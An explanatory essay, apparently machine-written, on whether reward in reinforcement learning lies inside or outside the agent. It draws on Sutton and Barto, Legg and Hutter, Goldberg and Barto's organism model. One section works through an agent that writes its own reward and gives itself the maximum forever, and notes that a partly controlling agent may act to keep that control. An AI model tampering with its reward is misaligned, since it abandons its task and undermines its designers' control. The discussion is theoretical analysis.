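# Whether Reward in Reinforcement Learning Is Internal or External to the Agent

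## What is reward, and what could it mean for it to be inside or outside the agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to maximize its total reward, a numerical score. Its first ideas came from experiments on animal learning, and many neuroscientists now use its algorithms as models of the brain. The part of the system that learns and chooses is the agent, and everything the agent deals with is the environment. In the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes reward as passing from the environment to the agent. But Barto's *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) places the source of every reward signal inside the animal or robot. The two statements are compatible because "inside the animal" and "inside the agent" are different places,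 and because "reward" refers to several different things.

### The learning loop

The agent and its environment interact in discrete steps. At step $t$, the agent receives some description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later, it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and is in a new state, $S_{t+1}$.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the simple example of a thermostat that has to learn its job. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. Physics determines how fast the room heats up, which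 the thermostat cannot change.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A good policy is one that brings in a lot of reward over the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 later rewards count almost as much as the next one. A thermostat that always keeps the temperature in the comfortable band collects a reward of 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

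A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if it then follows a certain policy. Value is easy to confuse with reward. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas illustrates the difference with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

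### How reward changes what the agent does

Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

- $Q(S_t, A_t)$ is the current estimate for the action the agent has just taken.
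- $\alpha$, the step size, determines how far a single experience moves the estimate.
- $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that has just arrived.
- $\gamma$ discounts what lies further off.
- $\max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$ is the estimate for the best action available in the new state.

Suppose a rat turns left at a junction and then walks down a corridor to some cheese. The reward is 1 at the cheese and 0 everywhere else, all estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After the first run, only the estimate for walking down the corridor has changed, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, the bracket for turning left is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, so the estimate for turning left rises to 0.225. Value has spread backwards from the cheese to the left turn, which has no reward of its own. With enough runs, the estimates settle at 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for the left turn.

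The quantity in the bracket is a form of temporal-difference error. The textbook's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* defines the basic version for states alone:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

- $\delta_t$ is the error, positive when things have gone better than the agent predicted.
- $V(S_t)$ is the earlier prediction of the return, made in the state the agent has just left.
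- $V(S_{t+1})$ is the new prediction, made one step later.
- $R_{t+1}$ and $\gamma$ do the same work as in Q-learning.

The chapter uses a drive home as its example. A driver leaves the office expecting the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and now expects to need 35 more minutes. If elapsed time stands in for reward and there is no discounting, the error is $5 + 35 - 30 = 10$ minutes. The driver can correct the first estimate immediately, without waiting for the trip to end.

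In both formulas the value estimates belong to the agent, which stores and revises them. Only $R_{t+1}$ has to come from somewhere else. Barto therefore distinguishes two components with similar names. The critic computes the reward signal and is usually treated as part of the environment, while the "adaptive critic" learns to predict the return and is part of the agent. So the disagreement over internal and external reward is about $R$, not the learned values. The distinction also matters in neuroscience. Haas recounts that the temporal-difference algorithm closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, so a burst of dopamine activity looks more like $\delta$ than like $R$. People who equate dopamine with reward confuse a quantity the agent computes with one it receives.

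### The cheese, the signal and the rule

Psychologists and neuroscientists generally use "reward" to mean something other than the number $R$. Barto cites the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as objects or events that bring us back for more, and reward signals as what certain neurons in the brain produce. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) therefore conclude in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that what reinforcement learning researchers call a reward is really a reward signal.

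In the rat example, the cheese is the rewarding object. Eating it triggers activity somewhere in the rat's nervous system, and this activity is the reward signal. In a computer model, the reward signal is the number that represents this activity. A brain probably has no single reward signal, so the $R$ in the equations is at best a summary of many signals. The reward function is the rule that determines how strong the signal is, given how much cheese the rat eats and the condition of its body.

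A rewarding object and a reward signal can each occur without the other. A piece of cheese that the rat never finds produces no signal. James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1954 that animals that are not deprived of anything will work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain, which seems to produce a signal without a rewarding object.

If "external" means outside the rat's body, the 'reward is external' claim is true of the cheese but false of the signal in the rat's brain. If "external" means outside the agent, the claim may be true of the signal too, because Barto takes the agent to be only the component that handles reward-based learning, and a signal from elsewhere in the brain reaches that component from outside.

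The term "reward function" is also used in different ways. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as only limited and possibly distorted information about a "true" reward function, meaning the goals people really have for the system. Barto uses the term more plainly, for whatever mapping the critic actually carries out, good or bad.

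### Four questions under one title

Asking whether reward is internal or external can amount to asking any of these:

1. Where does the computation of the signal take place?
2. What information does the signal depend on?
3. Who or what fixed the reward function?
4. Can the agent change the reward function?

Writers often answer one of these questions and apply the answer to another. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) contrasts biological rewards, which arise within the organism, with the external rewards of reinforcement learning, such as the points in a video game or a win or loss at chess. But a few lines of code compute the chess result, normally on the same computer as the learner. If the rat's signal is internal because it arises inside the rat, the chess score is internal to the machine in much the same way. The difference is that a programmer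 wrote the rule for the chess score, while nobody wrote the rule for the rat's signal.

A reward signal that arises inside the organism can carry information from outside it. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes systems in which a reward model sits in the same "organism" as the agent and turns outside stimuli, such as a parent's praise, into reward signals. The signal depends on both the praise and the state of the reward model, which is still learning. At the other extreme, some reward functions depend only on externally visible things such as actions and behaviour. *Reward Function Design* coins the term "behaviorist rewards" for these. An engineer could still build the circuit that computes a behaviorist reward into a robot's head.

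On who sets the reward function, the textbook tells its reader that the reward signal is "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) notes that "your" refers to a third party, who is neither the agent nor the environment. Animals have no obvious equivalent of this third party, so Juechems and Summerfield ask in *Where does value come from?* how the external reward function comes about for biological systems.

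Every agent influences its reward signals, since acting well consists of doing so, but this doesn't require changing its reward function. A rat that walks to the cheese changes the signal it gets, but not the reward function, the rule that determines that signal. To change the reward function, the rat would have to make, say, cardboard produce the signal that cheese produces now.

Here are a household thermostat, a chess program and a hungry rat on all four questions:

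| | Thermostat | Chess program | Hungry rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the computation take place? | In the casing, where a part compares temperature with setpoint | In the game code, on the same machine but outside the learning component | In the nervous system |
| What does the signal depend on? | Room temperature and setpoint | The result of the game | The food and the state of the rat's body |
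| Who or what fixed the function? | The manufacturer, and the user who turns the dial | The programmer | Evolution |
| Can the agent change it? | No | No | Not the rule, though eating changes the bodily state that enters into it |

The wall thermostat has a column even though, unlike the learning thermostat described earlier, it doesn't learn and has no reward signal in the strict sense. The nearest thing it has is the gap between the temperature and the setpoint. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the setpoint as a minimal mandate and says the thermostat merely compares the temperature with it. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), an existing thermostat won't adapt if someone changes how the heater works, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Any goal-directedness the thermostat has comes largely from the process that made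 it.

A system's behaviour alone doesn't determine what its reward function is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which an observer can still describe as having the goal of 20°. To identify the thermostat's reward function, one has to examine its mechanism and find out who made it.

The answers are clearer for chess. The natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The program's own condition doesn't affect the reward, so a beginner program and a master program get the same number for the same result.

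The rat differs in this respect because, as *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* points out, the pull of food depends on how full the animal already is. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained rats to run along an alleyway for food. Hungry rats ran consistently faster than well-fed ones. Rats that were trained hungry and then tested well fed slowed down immediately, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. This is good evidence that the state of the body affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that it affects the reward signal. Hunger evidently also influences behaviour directly, so a slower run may not mean a smaller reward.

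Hunger also shows that motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate outcome. Aubret and colleagues classify searching for food out of hunger as extrinsic, but also as internal because the motivation comes from the body.

The entry "evolution" rests on the standard assumption that the theory's primary rewards correspond to responses that natural selection built into animals. How well the whole scheme fits real creatures is still an open question. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from the question of what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in us.

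### Autonomy and heteronomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says that to be autonomous is "to be a law to oneself". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Kant to explain the opposite, heteronomy, which is obeying a law that others impose rather than a self-imposed one.

Whether reward comes from inside or outside an agent seems to bear on whether the agent's goals are its own. Sutton and Barto propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. If so, whatever produces the reward sets the agent's goals. An agent whose reward comes from outside therefore seems to pursue goals set for it, while an organism that produces its own reward seems to set its own.

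Whether the appearance is right depends on what self-government requires and which of the four questions is relevant to it. Kant counted even the pursuit of one's own happiness as heteronomy, so for him a motive could arise entirely within a person and still not be a law the person had made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives a less strict account, in which self-government means living by reasons and motives that people take as their own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting forces from outside.

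## Why does the standard textbook put reward outside the agent?

Sutton and Barto put reward outside the agent because reward defines the agent's task, and a learner that could rewrite its task at will would have nothing to learn. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they grant that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count those rewards as external.

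### A boundary of control

The chapter models a learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. One function describes the whole environment:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

The textbook's dynamics function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. The reward comes out of the same function as the next state, and the agent supplies only $a$.

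The general rule is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is outside it. One of the chapter's examples is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent makes only high-level decisions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. The robot's battery, arm and navigation system are part of the environment. The agent can choose to recharge, for example, but it can't set the battery level directly. Reward is outside the agent for the same reason. The robot gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue it, and the agent can look for cans but can't give itself the reward for finding one. For a person, the same rule makes the muscles, skeleton and sense organs part of the environment.

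The boundary between agent and environment doesn't depend on what the agent knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still find the task hard, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The boundary also doesn't depend on what the reward measures. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives the example of a solar panel station whose agent uses some of the electricity for computing. A reward for net power depends partly on the agent's own computation, but the agent still can't set that reward arbitrarily.

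The line between agent and environment can also be drawn in different places. In an exercise in the textbook chapter, Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tires, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. A complicated robot may contain several agents, where a high-level agent's decisions are part of the state a lower-level agent faces. Wherever the line is drawn, Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent, because changing the reward changes the task. For example, if a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces as well as for winning, the program may learn to capture pieces and lose, even though the rules of chess haven't changed.

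Recent work mostly keeps the convention. In the loop that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents, the environment responds to each action with a reward, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) defines reward as feedback from the environment. But *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) explicitly leaves open whether the reward comes from the environment or the agent.

### Reward as part of what the agent perceives

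Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, reach a similar arrangement from a different starting point. They want to measure how well any machine can achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they need a way to tell any machine what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining it in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, even dogs and cats. They therefore add a channel that carries a single number for how good the agent's current situation is.

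This number is part of the agent's perception, or percept. Each percept is a pair consisting of an observation and a reward, such as (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3). The interaction is a history of observations, rewards and actions:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of the next pair $o_k r_k$ given everything before it. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same fixed goal of getting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the goal can be anything, because $\mu$ determines what leads to reward.

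Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), illustrates this with a game in which the "environment" both tosses two 50-cent coins and pays the player. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is $1 or nothing.

Putting the payment into $\mu$ makes their measure of intelligence very compact:

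$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of an environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.

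The formula has no separate term for goals, so a maze with cheese in the left arm and the same maze with cheese in the right arm are two different environments, and the sum includes both. Testing an agent on a new goal only requires specifying a new environment.

That is a good reason, but it is one of convenience, and Legg and Hutter don't claim otherwise. In the 2006 paper they say that, strictly speaking, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. In humans the interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot. They ask whether reward should therefore be part of the agent. They conclude that the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent. For their purposes,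 they think folding the goal system into the environment is enough.

### What happens if the agent can write its own reward

Legg and Hutter don't put the goal system inside the agent because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. The arithmetic is short. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent choose, along with each action, the number it will receive. It does best by choosing 1 every time, and its return is then

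$$G = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ removes the first term and leaves the rest, so $G - \gamma G = 1$ and

$$G = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 10. No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can earn more. The soda-can robot earns 10 whether it collects every can in the building or sits facing a wall. The learning thermostat from the previous section earned 10 only if it kept the room comfortable.

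The learning rule also has no error to learn from once the value estimate for every action has reached 10, because the error after any step is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$. All the actions have the same estimate, so the estimates give no reason to prefer one. The agent has learned to write down a reward of 1, which would have been the right thing to learn in any other world too.

A fully external reward can be empty in the same way. *Universal Intelligence* describes a very complex environment where the reward is always maximal, whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including one that does nothing. The problem is that the reward doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in the world, and letting the agent choose its reward freely is one way this can happen.

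So the argument supports calling reward "external" only in the sense that the agent can't set it at will. The reward function can still be inside the robot's casing, inside the skull, or even in the same program as the learner, as long as the learner can't rewrite it. Humans seem to be in this position. As Legg and Hutter point out, people can't easily give themselves constant maximum reward without drugs that interfere with pleasure and pain. The derivation also assumes that the agent has complete control over its reward and that nothing can interrupt the stream of rewards. An agent with only partial control may still have to act on the world to keep or increase that control.

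### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, objects that the world doesn't provide rewards. It only changes state, and the agent turns that change into reward. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post that credits this view to Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, supports it with an argument from perception. A brain receives electrical spikes from other neurons and has to infer from them what is in the world. Photons exist in the world, but the brain constructs color. The post argues that an agent must likewise infer its rewards from the changes it observes, so the reward mechanism belongs in the agent.

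This argument against the textbook is weaker than it looks, because Sutton and Barto already accept that reward is computed in the body. The post also argues that a completely intrinsic reward breaks a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that reward comes from the environment. That follows only if "the environment" means the world outside the body, which is not how the textbook uses the term.

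The objection is more interesting as a proposal about how to divide up the mathematics. Suppose the reward is fixed once we know the state, the action and the next state. Then the textbook's single function splits into two:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } r = R(s, a, s') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T$ describes how the world changes, and $R$ is the reward function. On the standard view, both belong to the environment. On Goldberg's view, only $T$ does, and $R$ belongs to the agent.

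A single step of Q-learning gives a way to test whether this makes any difference. Suppose the soda-can robot has just picked up a can. Its old estimate for the action was 2, the best estimate in the new state is 4, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If picking up the can gives a reward of 1, the new estimate is

$$2 + 0.5\,[1 + 0.9 \times 4 - 2] = 3.3$$

The answer is 3.3 whether the 1 comes from a sensor in the bin, a person with a clicker or a line of code next to the learner. Now take a second robot with the same estimates, whose reward function gives −1 for the same event because its owner wants the cans left alone:

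$$2 + 0.5\,[-1 + 0.9 \times 4 - 2] = 2.3$$

The office, the can and the learning algorithm are the same for both robots. In the textbook's terms, they face two different MDPs, one where cans are good and one where they are bad. In Goldberg's terms, they are two players in one world, and the goals are part of the players rather than the game.

Ordinary usage supports Goldberg's view here. The rules of chess determine which player has won, but they don't make winning desirable. A parent who is trying to lose to a small child is still playing chess, and it would be odd to say the parent is in a different environment from an opponent who is trying to win. The textbook's version is more natural when an engineer has a particular job in mind, such as having a robot collect cans in an office. For that engineer, a description of the office is useful only if it includes whether cans are wanted.

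### Control against generality

Sutton and Barto would reply with the rule about arbitrary control. If the second robot's learner can't change the −1 at will, the −1 is outside the learner, even if the code that produces it is in the same machine. If the learner could change it, this would become the empty problem in which everything gets a reward of 10.

Goldberg argues that leaving reward out of the environment is more general. An environment that specifies only how states change can contain any number of agents with different goals. Building in a reward fixes one goal in advance, so the standard approach looks like a special case.

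Putting reward in the agent makes the framework more general, but it isn't the only way to do so. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) separates the environment, which covers where the agent is and what it can do, from the task, which adds a reward function. One environment can then support any number of tasks. Legg and Hutter's three-part framework has the same advantage. Goldberg's version also needs some form of the textbook's restriction, because an agent that holds $R$ and can edit it freely will set it to 1 everywhere. Whatever does the learning must therefore be unable to change $R$.

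Given that restriction, much of the dispute is about what to call the agent. Sutton and Barto use the word for the learner alone, while Goldberg uses it for the learner together with its reward function. The three-part picture seems clearest because it shows the reward function separately, without settling by definition whether it belongs to the agent.

The two placements still differ substantively in what the reward can depend on. A reward function in the environment can depend on anything there, including things the agent never observes, such as the opinion of a judge in another room. A reward function inside the agent can depend only on the agent's observations, which may be wrong. For example, a robot that rewards itself for picking up empty cans will also do so for a full can it mistakes for an empty one. In a plain MDP, the agent observes the whole state, so moving $R$ inside the agent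 doesn't change the reward, but few real machines or animals observe the whole state.

### When moving the boundary changes the values

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, discusses another case where the boundary can move. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to the learning network. An engineer can count this step as part of either the environment or the agent. This choice doesn't change the software, but it can change the optimal value function, $Q^*$.

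His smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often, and only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only candidate function assigns 0.5 to both. If the step that blurs A and B together is part of the environment, there is only one situation, its true value is 0.5, and the learner is right. If the blurring happens inside the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong about both. A standard theorem guarantees a performance of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second. The second guarantee is useless because rewards here are never below 0, and with only one action the learner could not have chosen a worse one.

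Value functions, the optimal policy and the optimal return all depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. The expected return of a fixed policy doesn't, because we can measure it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Many learning algorithms also follow the same steps wherever we draw the boundary, once the engineer has fixed the set of functions the learner can represent. Methods that plan by resetting the world to an earlier state are an exception, because the boundary affects what they have to reset, and restoring a computer's entire memory is different from replaying the same observations.

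Jiang's boundary concerns how observations are processed, and he doesn't discuss moving the reward. But his reasoning also applies to Goldberg's proposal. Computing the same reward in a different place doesn't change the values, as with the 3.3 in the Q-learning example. The values change if the move also changes what the learner can tell apart.

The way the designer divides up the machine can affect its behavior by changing what information reaches the learner. Suppose the can robot's reward function gives 1 for a can when the bin is nearly empty and 0 when it is nearly full, the two conditions are equally common, and waiting always gives 0.6. Suppose also that only the next reward counts and that searching always finds a can. A learner that can read the bin level will search when the bin is nearly empty and wait when it is nearly full, for an average reward of 0.8. If only the part that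 computes the reward can read the bin level, the learner can't tell the two conditions apart. Searching then earns an average of 0.5, so the learner will always wait and get 0.6.

### A field with no standard model of an agent

It would be easier to say whether reward belongs in the agent if researchers agreed on what an agent contains. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes the field for lacking this agreement. The field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP and its many variants, but no equivalent for agents. Q-learning doesn't fill the gap, because it is one procedure that an agent might run, whereas the MDP covers a whole family of problems. The paper uses the term "environment spotlight" for researchers' habit of modeling environments in detail while treating the agent as little more than a means of producing a solution.

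As a result, there is no agreed place inside an agent for a reward function. Abel and colleagues list the agent-environment boundary among the questions that are hard to study in general without a model of the agent. They want to balance the focus on environments rather than abandon it, and they don't claim that reward belongs inside the agent. Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, an account of a talk by Abel, describes one candidate model. It is a machine with a finite set of internal states, a rule for updating them and a policy that selects actions based on them. The description has no separate place for reward.

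Sutton (2022) proposed a "common model of the intelligent agent" that he thinks psychology, economics, neuroscience and other fields could share. He lists the goal, along with input and output, as an aspect of the agent's interaction with its world, and lists perception, decision-making and internal evaluation as components of the agent. This matches the textbook's division, in which the agent evaluates its prospects internally, using a standard it receives from outside.

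### What the reward hypothesis is about

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all goals come down to maximizing expected total reward. The hypothesis concerns what rewards can express. It describes reward as a signal that the agent receives, which suggests a sender, but it doesn't specify who or what the sender is.

Abel and colleagues explain this through an analysis that Michael Bowling and others published in 2023. The analysis first makes the hypothesis precise. Goals become preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over possible histories. A reward function captures those preferences if it ranks agents in the same order as the preferences do. A reward function that depends only on the current step, together with a discount rate, can then capture the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

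- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
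- **Temporal γ-indifference:** discounting stays consistent over time.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but not everyone's preferences satisfy them. Completeness fails for someone who thinks that a walk on the beach and a good breakfast, or happiness and justice, have no common measure. Some ways of caring about risk, such as giving extra weight to certainty, violate independence. If a person's goals violate any of the five axioms, no reward function of this kind fully captures those goals.

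Hadi reports that Michael DeWeese, at Abel's talk, doubted that this was a serious problem and defended reward on practical grounds. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that works for things as different as walking on the beach and eating an apple, and that apparent violations may come from the shortcuts of a limited brain. Whether he is right doesn't depend on where the reward function is. A goal that breaks the completeness axiom can't be written as a reward function in either a game's scoring code or a robot's head. If a goal satisfies all five axioms, a suitable reward function exists, but that doesn't tell us whether a designer, an environment or an organism supplies it.

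When someone at the talk asked how the reward hypothesis relates to the origin of rewards, Abel answered that the two questions can be addressed separately. The hypothesis starts from preferences and leaves open where they come from. But he saw one connection, which is that anyone who accepts the five axioms can ask how the mechanism that produces an agent's rewards came to satisfy those axioms.

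## What changes when the animal's body is counted as part of the environment?

Counting the body as part of the environment changes the picture of where an animal's reward signals arise, but not the equations of reinforcement learning. The signals arise inside the animal but outside the part of it that learns. Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) redrew the field's standard diagram to show this in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*. They wanted machines that learn through play and curiosity, which many people thought reinforcement learning couldn't provide because its reward seemed to come from the outside world.

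### The organism diagram

The standard diagram of the learning loop has two boxes, an agent and an environment. The critic, which computes the reward signal, is in the environment box.

Barto and colleagues split the environment box in two. The external environment is everything outside the animal's body. The internal environment is everything inside the body except the learning agent, including the muscles, the blood sugar level, memories and the critic. A shaded area around the agent and the internal environment marks the "organism". The loop now has more steps:

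1. The external environment sends sensations to the internal environment.
2. The internal environment combines these with the body's own condition and passes a state to the agent.
3. The critic, in the internal environment, sends the agent a reward signal.
4. The agent makes a decision.
5. The internal environment turns the decision into an action on the outside world.

In the diagram, no arrow connects the agent directly to the external environment. A decision doesn't have to lead to movement. For example, Barto mentions that the agent might control the secretion of a hormone. He adds that one organism might contain several learning agents, each with its own reward signal.

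### One rat in both diagrams

Suppose a hungry rat is at a junction in a maze, with cheese at the end of the left corridor. In the standard diagram, the environment gives the agent the state "at the junction", and the agent chooses "turn left". The environment then returns the state "in the corridor" and a reward of 0. The agent next chooses to walk on and eat, and the environment returns a reward of 1, so the reward seems to come from the maze.

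In the redrawn diagram, the smell of the cheese reaches the rat's nose as a sensation. The internal environment combines it with the rat's low blood sugar and its memory of earlier runs, and passes the resulting state to the agent. The agent decides to turn left, and the rat's legs carry out the turn. At the end of the corridor, the agent decides to eat, and the rat's jaws carry out that action. The taste is another sensation, and the critic, which also registers the hunger, sends a reward signal of 1. The agent's estimate for eating rises by the same amount in either diagram.

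Suppose the rat runs again after eating its fill, and the critic sends a reward of only 0.2 for the same cheese. In the redrawn diagram, the reward drops because the internal environment has changed. Someone who takes "the environment" to mean only the maze would see the same event produce a reward of 1 on some days and 0.2 on others. A learner with no information about hunger would average the two, like the can robot whose learner couldn't read the bin level.

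Barto therefore divides the state into an internal part, $i$, and an external part, $e$. This division also shows why the textbook's mathematics survives. If $d$ is the agent's decision and $a$ is what the body then does, the textbook's dynamics function splits into three factors:

$$p(i', e', r \mid i, e, d) = \sum_a B(a \mid i, d)\; W(e' \mid e, a)\; C(i', r \mid i, a, e')$$

- $B$ describes how the body carries out the decision, which depends on its condition. A tired rat runs slowly.
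- $W$ describes how the outside world responds.
- $C$ describes how the body's condition changes and what reward, $r$, the critic computes.
- The sum covers every action that the decision might produce.

The left-hand side is still one function that gives the next state and the reward, but it takes a decision as input where the textbook's function takes an action. A learning algorithm that works with the undivided function works equally well with the product. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote in 2010 that their refinements "do not materially change the RL framework" and only make it less abstract and less likely to mislead.

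### All of an animal's reward signals are internal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, concluded from the diagram that "all rewards are internal" and that distinguishing internal from external rewards is therefore not useful. The 2010 paper limits the claim to reward signals. A pat on the head is an external event, but the animal's nervous system has to convert it into a reward signal. Other reward signals depend on both an outside event and the state of the body, as when a thirsty animal drinks. Barto thinks some, such as those from recalling a memory, may need no outside event.

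Counting the animal's body as part of the environment is compatible with the textbook, where reward is external because the agent can't set it at will. The rat's critic is inside the organism but outside the learning agent. Barto and colleagues credit Sutton and Barto with warning that the agent in the standard diagram isn't a whole animal.

The claim is convincing for animals, because the outside world sends them light, sound, chemicals and pressure but never a reward signal. It is less convincing for machines. Suppose a trainer types in a number and a robot's receiver passes it unchanged to the learning program. The trainer has done all the evaluating, even though we could call the receiver a critic and the reward internal. An animal's critic does its own evaluating, so a dog may enjoy a pat from its owner but dislike the same pat from a stranger.

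In their 2004 paper, Barto and colleagues wrote that all reward is *intrinsic*. The 2009 paper avoids a common confusion by calling all reward *internal* instead and using "intrinsic" for something else.

### Internal and intrinsic

The term "intrinsic motivation" apparently first appeared in a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He found that rhesus monkeys would work on complicated mechanical puzzles for hours, and learn to undo the latches without mistakes, even though they got no food or other reward. They seemed to do it for its own sake.

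The line between the internal and external environments doesn't separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. The monkeys' interest depended partly on the puzzle, which was outside them, and the appeal of food, a standard extrinsic reward, depends partly on hunger. Barto describes a 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise that shows how the two environments combine. They put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had vertical stripes, which flickered past as a rat ran, and the other had horizontal stripes, which looked much the same throughout. Rats that had first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but the opposite change was rare. In a further test with horizontal stripes and plain walls, the rats moved towards the stripes, which were now the more complex pattern. The walls stayed the same while the rats' preferences changed, presumably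 because they had got used to the simpler pattern.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, found the psychological theories too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent. They replaced them with a typology of rewards that a machine could compute. Imagine a robot with a ball:

- A *knowledge-based* reward compares what the robot predicted with what it then senses. The robot might get a reward when the ball rolls somewhere unexpected.
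- A *competence-based* reward compares a goal the robot has set itself with what it achieves, such as hitting a bell with the ball.
- A *morphological* reward compares the signals from different sensors at the same moment, without using anything the robot has learned. An example would be a reward whenever sound and movement change together.

Knowledge-based and competence-based rewards usually change as the robot learns, so a toy can become boring. Morphological rewards usually stay fixed.

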